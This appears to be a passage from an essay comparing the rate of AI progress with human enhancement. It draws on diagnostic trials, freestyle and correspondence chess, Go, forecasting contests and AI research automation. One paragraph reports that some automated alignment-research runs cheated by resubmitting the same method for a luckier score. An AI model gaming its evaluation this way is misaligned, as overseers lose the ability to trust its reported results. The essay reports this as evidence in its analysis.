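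In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. The doubling time is about seven months for 2019 to 2025, but 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024. The horizon grows a little over threefold in a year at the seven-month rate and about seventeenfold at the 89-day rate.

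These figures are uncertain. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the results of recent models by up to 20 per cent. At the fastest rate, AI would make up that difference in about a month. A bigger problem is that METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the newest systems. It estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's figures therefore can't show whether the fast trend continued through the rest of 2026.

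A long horizon also doesn't make a system dependable. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simple model in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in human time. If H is the horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/H)

A system with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of 14 minutes. An employer who needs near-perfect work could therefore use it only for much shorter tasks than one who can check the results and discard failures. Under this model, a system doubles its horizon by halving its failure rate. Horizons at stricter success rates have also been growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for the horizon at 80 per cent success.

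The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. These scores resemble IQs but are unrelated to them, as Epoch chose the scale for convenience. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Later scores have roughly followed that trend. The index therefore supports the view that AI progress accelerated in 2024, but it does not show a further acceleration since.

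Some measures of AI performance have hardly moved. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on tasks from its own research as flat while benchmark scores were rising. One company's tasks are a narrow sample, but they are closer to real work than the tasks METR designed to have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The best systems also failed to finish most of the office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*. Flat results on difficult work can hide progress if a system gets further through each task without finishing more of them. Naam's reading is a good reason not to treat METR's doubling time as the rate at which AI becomes useful, but it suggests an advantage for enhanced people only if they are improving on the same tasks.

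### Whether biology has the steeper slope

With their units attached, the main rates are:

| Quantity | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of reading a human genome, in dollars | 2003–2020 | Halved about every 9 months |
| Neurons recorded at once | 1950s–2011 | Doubled about every 7 years |
| Best cursor speed with an implant, in bits per second | 2017–2026 | Doubled about every 6 years |
| Neurons in the largest complete brain map | 1986–2024 | Doubled about every 4 years |
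| Average IQ, if all parents chose the best of ten embryos | Each generation | Up by at most 5 points |
| METR's time horizon, in hours of human work | 2019–2025 | Doubled about every 7 months |
| METR's time horizon, in hours of human work | From 2024 | Doubled about every 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, in points | From 2024 | Up by about 15 points a year |

Church was right that DNA sequencing had improved faster than computing. The fall in sequencing costs that he cited, counted from the end of the Human Genome Project in 2003, means that the price halved about every nine months, compared with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. He told the Future of Life Institute that no law of physics would stop the price from falling another million-fold. Biology would have been ahead if the two fields competed on the price of their basic operations.

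The price of reading DNA has fallen ten-million-fold, but the best way to use the data to raise intelligence is still to choose among embryos, for a gain of a few IQ points. The obstacles now are discovering which variants matter and then waiting for children to grow up. Church described "a great vast amount of ignorance" about what genes do, although he thought it might matter less than people suppose, because he was mainly interested in preventing disease.

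Implants have also improved, but mostly towards the level of a healthy person with a keyboard, and drugs add little for healthy adults. No study has yet shown enhancement raising human cognitive ability year after year, so there is no measured rate to compare with AI's. Laboratory-grown eggs or safe gene editing at many sites could raise ability in one large jump, but the first people to benefit would need about twenty years to grow up and train.

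## Controlled experiments: people with AI against AI alone

People can already use AI through a screen, without waiting for a new generation to grow up, and researchers have compared their work with that of AI alone. A person with AI outperforms AI alone when the person helps more than they hinder. To test this, an experimenter needs scores on the same tasks from people alone, AI alone, and people with AI.

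Many studies leave out AI alone. They compare people who have AI with people who don't, and if the AI helps, the researchers report augmentation. Synergy is harder to achieve, because the team has to beat both of its members. These invented scores show how a team can manage one without the other:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Gain over the person | Gain over the better member |
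|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading scans | 60 | 80 | 72 | +12 | −8 |
| Planning treatment | 60 | 80 | 85 | +25 | +5 |

The AI makes the person much better at both tasks. But in scan reading, the AI alone is 8 points more accurate than the person with AI, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy would use the AI alone. Both tasks would look like successes in a study without an AI-alone group.

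### What the pooled experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different kinds of score on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which apart from a small correction is

g = (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

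People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but fell short of the better member by 0.23. That average hides large differences:

| Experiments | Team compared with its better member (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 |

The gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creating and choosing probably isn't. There is much firmer evidence that it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for people with the AI. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI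 was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone scored 81 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

If these findings are right, enhancement could turn a human-AI team that loses to AI alone into one that wins, by making the person better than the AI at the task. Progress in AI has the opposite effect, since each improvement increases the number of tasks at which teams lose. However, the figures compare different experiments, and no participant was enhanced partway through.

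The same three researchers published a larger analysis in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the papers, and checked samples of 30 by hand at each stage. This time they included only generative AI, which produces text or images. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person scored higher than about 70 per cent of unassisted people.

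Only 171 of the results included AI alone, and in those the teams fell short of their better member by 0.35. The margins of error of the two analyses overlap, so the loss may not have grown since 2024. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because when a person and an AI system are about equally good, the team has to beat whichever got luckier in the test.

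### Doctors and difficult cases

Medical diagnosis has some of the most detailed three-way comparisons. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen the answers in training. Doctors listed possible diagnoses, gave evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

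Half the doctors could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference works, and their median score was 76 per cent. The others had only the reference works and scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases. Their 97 participants were mostly kidney specialists working in France. Those in the AI group wrote down their own diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three. Participants without AI were right 37.2 per cent of the time and those with AI 57.5 per cent. GPT-5 alone was right 77.1 per cent of the time, about 20 points more than the participants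 who used it.

People working with AI can outperform AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, students with a language model were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone. The paper describes this result as rare. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled clinical studies and found that people with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

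### Why people lower the score

A person checking an AI system's answers can fix some of its mistakes, but can also spoil some of its correct answers. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases. If the person spoils a share s of its right answers and fixes a share f of its wrong ones, the team's accuracy is

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × f

The team beats the AI only if (1 − a) × f is greater than a × s, where a is the AI's accuracy, f is the share of its mistakes that the person fixes, and s is the share of its right answers that the person spoils. If the person fixes half of the mistakes and the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, the team wins as long as the person spoils fewer than one in 3 right answers. The limit falls to one in 18 when the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and to one in 198 at 99 per cent. A person who improves a mediocre system can therefore make an excellent one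 worse, even if f and s stay the same.

In the kidney trial, the main problem was that doctors ignored good advice. When a participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, the participant took up the correct diagnosis in only 85 of 178 cases. Only one of the 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the participant saw a wrong suggestion, perhaps partly because participants could submit three diagnoses and so could add the AI's without dropping their own.

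These counts also show how much better a team could have done. The 69 right answers were 25.4 per cent of the AI group's first answers, so there were about 272 in all. In 247 of those cases, the participant, GPT-5 or both had the right diagnosis. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored about 91 per cent, compared with GPT-5's 77.1. The doctors apparently knew some things that GPT-5 didn't, but nobody can always judge correctly whom to believe.

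Accepting wrong advice is harder to measure, because a doctor who agrees with a mistaken AI system might have made the same mistake anyway. To account for this, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations in which doctors could see an AI assistant's suggestions with others in which the suggestions were hidden. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients while the assistant listened. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see its suggestions and 38.8 per cent if they couldn't. With so few doctors, the difference could be due to chance. Overall, seeing the suggestions raised accuracy from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent.

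People also have trouble noticing when AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes a study of 185 medical students, in which AI made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated AI as more influential than the other students did, so these ratings did not show whether it had helped or harmed them.

Poor prompting is another possible cause. Goh's team refined its instructions to GPT-4 over several attempts before testing it alone, while many of the doctors had hardly used a chatbot. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the trial never tested this explanation. The doctors' prompting can't explain the gap in the kidney trial, because the researchers prepared GPT-5's suggestions in advance and the doctors didn't need to ask for them.

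The person can also bias the AI's answer. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), some doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer still influenced it. A team that works this way loses much of the benefit of a second opinion.

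### Training and better teamwork

To fix the problem that Goh's trial had exposed, Everett and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the doctor's, pointed out where they disagreed and criticised both. Seventy American doctors took part. Those who consulted the AI from the start scored 85 per cent, and those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82 per cent, against 75 per cent without AI. The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the abstract and 87 per cent according to the results section. With either figure, its lead over the teams could have been due to chance. Structured teamwork thus closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, but the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

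*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4 per cent and those without it 42.6 per cent, a far larger gain than Goh's team had found. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the training.

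| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, 70 doctors | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, 97 participants | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The trials used different cases and scoring, so scores can be compared only within a row. AI alone had the highest score in every row, including those where the doctors had training or a system designed for teamwork.

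A short lesson can help people get more out of AI. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, trainee radiologists did significantly better with a language model than with an ordinary internet search only after a ten-minute tutorial on using it. But training doesn't reliably protect against bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which some AI-trained doctors received error-free advice and others received advice containing errors. AI-Rx, a medical newsletter and so a weaker source, gives what appear to be the results, 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice and about 14 points less for the other group.

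Explanations and confidence ratings, which might help people decide when to trust AI, made no significant difference to team performance in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though the studies that used them may also have differed in other ways. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found large differences in doctors' accuracy between formats of the model's output in a radiology experiment. The standard output raised accuracy by 5 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

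Dividing the work between the person and the AI is more promising. If the AI alone does the parts it is better at, the person can't make those parts worse. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way in advance, and their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was too uncertain to count as evidence. By 2026 there were more such experiments, and teams that divided the work did better than those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is an association, and that controlled experiments have yet to test whether dividing the work causes the improvement.

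People in experiments might also learn when to trust AI if they had the chance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 analysis, argues that researchers have neglected such learning. It adds that synergy is common when people and AI judge separately and a formula combines their answers.

A person who is clearly a weaker judge than an AI system can still improve on its estimates, if the right formula is used to combine them. Suppose that the AI's estimates are typically off by 10 and the person's by 20, and that their errors are unrelated. The plain average is typically off by 11.2, which is worse than the AI alone. Giving the AI's estimate four times the weight of the person's reduces the typical error to 8.9, which is better than either alone.

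That help has limits. If the correlation between this person's errors and the AI's is 0.5, the best weight for the person's estimate is zero. If the AI improves until it is typically off by only 1, a person who is still off by 20 can reduce the error by about 0.1 per cent, even with unrelated errors and perfect weights, and few employers would pay for so small an improvement.

### Automated researchers

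Research is more open-ended than diagnosis, where somebody already knows the right answer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared human and automated researchers at training language models out of bad habits such as deceiving or flattering users. The automated researchers, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and building on each other's results. The 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method.

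Each method was scored by the fraction of the gap it closed between an untrained model's result and a perfect one. People submitted ideas for seven of the bad habits, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The automated researchers took an average of 6.4 hours to pull ahead. Each one cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computers that trained the models, while the people earned $150 an hour.

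Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the automated score was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. A person with 150 attempts would presumably have done better too, though it would have taken them far longer.

Chen and colleagues also tested a kind of hybrid. They started 30 automated runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction, and the human ideas brought no improvement. This is evidence against adding a person only at the start, but it doesn't test a researcher who follows the work and steps in when it goes wrong. There was some need for such oversight, since 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs involved cheating, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. But another AI system, which had to approve each method's code, did much of the checking.

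### From ordinary users to enhanced ones

Tasks with a fixed answer favour AI alone. In the diagnosis trials, doctors had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant facts and written them up, so even the AI working "alone" relied on human work. A real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly, and somebody has to ask the right question. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published up to September 2025. According to Bentegeac and colleagues' summary of that review, language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies tested models that are now well out of date.

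The people in these experiments had unenhanced brains and used ordinary screens, so the results describe people working with AI today. How much enhancement would change the results depends on what it improves. The kidney doctors saw the AI's correct diagnosis and rejected it, so they needed better judgement about when to believe the AI, and a faster connection to the computer would have done little to help.

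There is some evidence that more skilled people form better teams with AI. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports how 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing advice from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The advice raised the accuracy of mid-career doctors from 42 to 69 per cent and that of senior doctors from 59 to 83 per cent. The senior doctors stayed about 15 points ahead although everyone had the same AI. An enhancement that gave people a senior specialist's judgement might therefore improve a human-AI team considerably, but to beat a very accurate AI system, the people would still have to change almost none of its right answers to wrong ones.

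A direct test would add a group of enhanced people with AI to the usual three. Researchers could try a modest version now by giving modafinil to half the doctors who use AI. But if the drug improved their scores by only 0.12 standard deviations, as it did in earlier trials of mental performance, the trial would need about 1,100 doctors in each group to detect the effect reliably, far more than the 97 participants in the whole kidney trial.

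## Records from contests and workplaces

People and machines have also competed outside the laboratory, for titles, prize money and pay. The longest record comes from chess, where people working with computers kept beating the best computers for years after the top human players had lost to machines.

### Chess in an afternoon

In 1993, Vinge proposed that some chess tournaments admit human–computer teams. Chess programs could already beat almost everyone, and he asked how a person might use one to play better than the program did alone. He thought admitting teams would help research on intelligence amplification, just as admitting computers had helped research on chess programs.

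Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, he arranged a match in León, Spain, in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each used a PC. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explained that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. The result suggests that a tool everybody has can shrink a very gifted person's lead, but it couldn't show whether a human with a computer was better than a computer alone, because no computer played alone.

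In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, human-computer teams dominated even the strongest computers, and Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that they used three ordinary computers and four chess programs and beat teams with grandmasters rated about 1,000 points above them. Without computers, a player that much weaker would expect to score about one point in 300 games.

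Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a good procedure for using computers could beat a strong player with a poor one. If he was right, an implant that gave its owner a grandmaster's chess ability would have helped less in that tournament than skill at running several programs.

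One surprising winner is weak evidence, though. The final lasted four games, and an entry built around Hydra won the second tournament in the series. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, won the third and the sixth, which fits the idea that knowing the software mattered. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) similarly found that engines (chess-playing programs) made ordinary chess skill obsolete as a source of advantage, while some people gained a new one from their skill at working with engines.

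The computer scientist Kenneth Regan made a broader comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, updated in 2013. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves from all eight tournaments in the series, held between 2005 and 2008, and from computers playing alone in the same years. Of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, 85 were by freestyle entrants. But freestyle entrants' mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

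Part of that result reflects unequal conditions, because many of the best computer performances came from matches with longer time limits than the teams had. Stockfish is also an imperfect measure of move quality, because it can't recognise a move better than any it would find itself. Regan's figures support a team advantage in those years, but a smaller one than Kasparov's account suggests.

### When the advantage ended

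In *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, a February 2010 message to a mailing list, the mathematician Timothy Chow doubted that the advantage would last (Chow, 2010). He pointed out that the amateurs had won two years before Rybka came to dominate computer chess. He thought people could contribute less and less, and that most future improvement would come from the machines.

By November 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen was asking whether the advantage had already gone. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), he listed four ways in which a person could help an engine:

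- telling it which lines of play to stop examining
- noticing where two programs disagree and having them look further
- deciding when a move deserves more time
- setting traps for an opponent whose prepared openings are known.

Cowen thought better engines made all of these harder to exploit except the second, and that even there people would have to search deeper to find a serious disagreement. They would also have more trouble deciding which program to trust, because they could no longer rely on each having well-known weaknesses.

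Whether people could help engines also depended on the time available. Cowen reported that around 2008 the best teams of people and engines beat engines alone in games of 90 minutes a side, but that by 2013 some players on a computer-chess forum thought people no longer added anything at that speed. Those players still expected people to help in games that allowed a day for each move. Cowen thought it clear that people had been unable to help for some time in games lasting a minute or less. Forum opinion isn't a controlled comparison, and Cowen called for systematic tests.

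Later results were mixed, then favored engines playing alone. Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that in a 2014 freestyle chess tournament, human–computer teams won 53 games and engines alone won 42, though he didn't say how many of each had entered. In a 2017 tournament with $20,000 in prizes, an engine came first and the best team came third.

At roughly an hour a side, teams were clearly competitive with the best machines from 2005 to 2008. Whether they still were by 2013 is doubtful, and they were behind in the 2017 tournament. Computers overtook the best unaided players some time between 1997, when Deep Blue won, and 2004, after which Kasparov thought the machines were too strong for matches between humans and computers to be interesting. Teams therefore stayed competitive for at least four years (2004 to 2008) and at most 20 (1997 to 2017) after computers overtook unaided players. Licklider's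 heavily hedged estimate of 15 years for using a human-computer partnership falls within that range.

### Chess with months to think

Correspondence chess players have days to choose each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. Nearly every serious contestant is therefore a human-engine team, and the human has far more time to contribute than players had in freestyle chess.

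In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, an American who won the federation's 32nd world championship in 2022, describes what people used to contribute. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which would have left him a pawn ahead in an ending that nobody could win. He had prepared a rook move that led to an ending he could win. The difference became apparent only far beyond the depth the engines searched, but Edwards had studied the endings himself. He won another game in 2017, against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, with a new move that he had found before play started and then checked by computer.

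According to Edwards, such wins became very rare once engines began using neural networks, which learn to judge positions from examples. In the 2020 world final, he tried to exploit engines' long-term planning when the pawns are locked together, which he believed was still poor. He planned to lure one of his opponent's pawns forward to a square where it would hurt his opponent. One step took him 37 moves. He thought he could force the next, but that would have taken over 50 moves, and a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. He changed plans and the game was drawn.

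Edwards (2023), in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, denied that he won the championship by having the best computers, and said that people had inspired and directed his new ideas. That may be true of how he played, but his championship is weak evidence that a person makes a difference. He won it on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins was due to a clerical error.

Records kept by the Correspondence Chess League of America, or CCLA, show how decisive games disappeared as computers improved:

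| World final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 85% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |

The dip in the draw rate in the 32nd final is misleading. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* notes that one player lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. Among the other 16 players, 97 per cent of games were drawn.

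*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and ten wins in the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, a former champion, rather than from better play. The ten players who received those wins shared the title. In the next year's report, Tani (2026) wrote that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, all of them drawn.

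Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the share of draws in many correspondence tournaments at about 98 per cent. Arno Nickel is a correspondence grandmaster who beat the chess computer Hydra in 2005, with two wins and a draw, in games that lasted months. Twenty years later he was organising a trial of a scoring system that gives more points for some draws than for others, because the usual methods could no longer separate the players.

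A draw between two hybrids doesn't prove that the people add nothing, because either hybrid might have lost by simply playing its engine's suggestions, and the finals have no engine-only entrants for comparison. But if skilled people still improved their engines' play, the most skilled should sometimes beat the others, and now they almost never do. Engines also draw most games against each other from the normal starting position, so organisers of engine tournaments often start them from positions that favour one side. Most likely, chess is a draw when both sides play well, and engines now play well enough that people can add almost nothing.

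The longer time limit had kept people useful for a while. Players in the 32nd final had an average of five days a move (50 days for every ten moves), compared with under three minutes in a typical freestyle game. Even someone who thought about a move for only an hour a day had over 100 times as long. Yet people seem to have lost their influence on correspondence games around 2021, only about eight years after Cowen raised doubts about 90-minute games. The comparison isn't exact, because the engines had more time as well, but it gives some reason to doubt that an enhancement that speeds up thinking would keep people useful for long.

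Church agreed in May 2020 that teams of people and AI were still the best at chess. That had stopped being true several years earlier for games lasting an afternoon. He had a better case for correspondence chess, where Edwards was still looking for ideas that engines missed, but 93 per cent of games in the latest completed final had been drawn. Church also told the Future of Life Institute that his claim about teams would become "even more true" if people altered their brains. But the difference between a good human player and a slightly better one has come to matter less in correspondence chess, so there is no obvious reason why a larger difference would matter much more.

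### Go

In the board game Go, machines overtook people so quickly that there was hardly any period when human-machine teams could lead. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. At the same event it beat a team of five professionals. Two other professionals played against each other, each alternating moves with AlphaGo, but because AlphaGo was on both sides, the game couldn't show whether a person improved its play.

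Professional Go players then learned from the machines. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions had changed little for decades, but it rose after AI surpassed them, and they also played more moves that nobody had tried before. This is a kind of enhancement, because the players kept their better judgement when playing without a computer. They still remained weaker than AI. In January 2018 a program from the Chinese company Tencent beat Ke Jie after giving him a two-stone head start, and programs have kept improving since.

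The clearest win for a person over a strong Go program came from a weakness that another program had found. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an AI system to attack KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The attacker won nearly all its games by exploiting KataGo's errors in evaluating certain circular groups of stones, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

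Pelrine's wins show that a machine can be far better than people on average and still have a gap in its understanding that a person can exploit. This supports the view that people should keep checking AI systems. It gives less support to the view that hybrids can compete with pure AI systems, because the attacking program exploited the same gap without human help.

### Programming and forecasting

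Programming contests use new problems each time, so entrants can't prepare openings as chess players do. In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour final held by AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, and an OpenAI system came second. Entrants had to find the best solution they could to a problem with no known perfect answer. That December, a system from the company Sakana AI came first among more than 800 entrants in a four-hour AtCoder contest of the same type.

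AI systems overtook student teams on shorter programming problems at about the same time. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest finals in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best university team solved 11. The rules barred students from using AI, so the result doesn't show how human-AI teams would perform. A freestyle programming contest, with separate categories for people, AI systems and human-AI teams, would be a better test. Without such a contest, nobody can date a period when human-AI teams had the advantage in programming, as is possible for chess.

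Forecasting contests come closer to that test. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events, runs a seasonal cup with questions about politics, economics and other news. An AI system from the British company Mantic finished eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won one of the cups in 2026. Each cup has so few questions that luck can affect who wins, so the win doesn't prove that the winner is the best forecaster. People who enter from home can also consult chatbots, so some who lost to the AI may well have been hybrids.

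There is better evidence that human and AI forecasts can improve each other. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) found that people forecast more accurately with a language model's help, though it did not show that they beat the best AI forecaster. A 2025 technical report on *AIA Forecaster*, a system built by the investment firm Bridgewater, compared the system's forecasts with market prices, which combine the judgements of many traders. On a set of difficult questions, the AI did worse than the market, but an average of the two did better than the market alone.

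In that case the traders and the AI did better together than either did alone, probably because they made different mistakes. It is uncertain whether this would still be true with the systems of 2026, especially if most traders come to rely on the same AI.

### How jobs differ from games

In these contests, teams were most useful when people could still recognise the machine's weaknesses and had time to act on them. As the machine improved, those weaknesses became rarer and took longer to find. Work might follow the same pattern, with people losing influence first over quick, repetitive decisions and last over those that take weeks.

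The rules of chess, however, define success in advance, so an engine can learn what works by playing millions of games against itself. Someone who asks for a better school timetable may not know what they want until they see a draft. A person who helps them work this out isn't competing with software at drawing up timetables, so better software needn't make that help less valuable. AI may also become good at asking people what they want, but chess results can't show how soon.

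Engineers are responsible for a collapsed bridge in a way that chess players are not for a lost game. Courts and customers may insist on a person who can explain a decision and bear the consequences, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. Similarly, in correspondence chess a person holds the title even when an engine finds most of the moves. Such rules can preserve a role for people long after their judgement has stopped improving the result, but an ordinary person can usually fill that role as well as an enhanced one.

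Many jobs also require access that software doesn't have. Both sides in chess can see the whole position, but an inspector may have to crawl under a house to find out why the floor is damp. Until a robot can do that, the AI depends on what the inspector sees. For these reasons, the 20 years or less that teams stayed ahead in chess are not a forecast for work in general. They are a more useful guide to tasks with clear goals, full information and quick scoring, including much of software development.

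### Software and research

He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 software developers whose output doubled with AI. The speed of human review then limited further gains, an example of how a human step slows a hybrid.

A company in that position could enhance its reviewers or, if it trusts AI, have AI do some of the reviewing, which is cheaper and available immediately. He and colleagues' result therefore shows that people affect the speed of the work at present. It doesn't show that people review better than AI, since a company may require human review so that somebody is accountable for mistakes.

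OpenAI's records indicate more clearly that people still improve the results. In September 2026 the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene. If those tasks would otherwise have failed, people more than doubled the number of successes. Some interventions may only have saved time, which would make people's contribution smaller.

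Those figures show humans working with AI beating AI alone by a wide margin, on tasks much longer than a freestyle chess game. They also show why a list of successful tasks can give a misleading impression of what AI does unaided. To track the team advantage over time, OpenAI would need to report, for each new model, how often its agents succeed at the same kinds of task without human help.

Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads". Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an error in how Claude judges its own role could affect both figures. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do advanced work, and a high figure supports its argument that the industry should slow down.

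If the trend is roughly right, the share of work Claude leads has risen very steeply, from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, or nearly five doublings. It can't double even twice more without exceeding 100 per cent, and the remaining work is probably harder to hand over than the part Claude already leads. The figure also measures who directs the work, not how good it is. Anthropic's researchers might hand over a project because Claude does it better than they would, or because Claude does it well enough and they have more important things to do.

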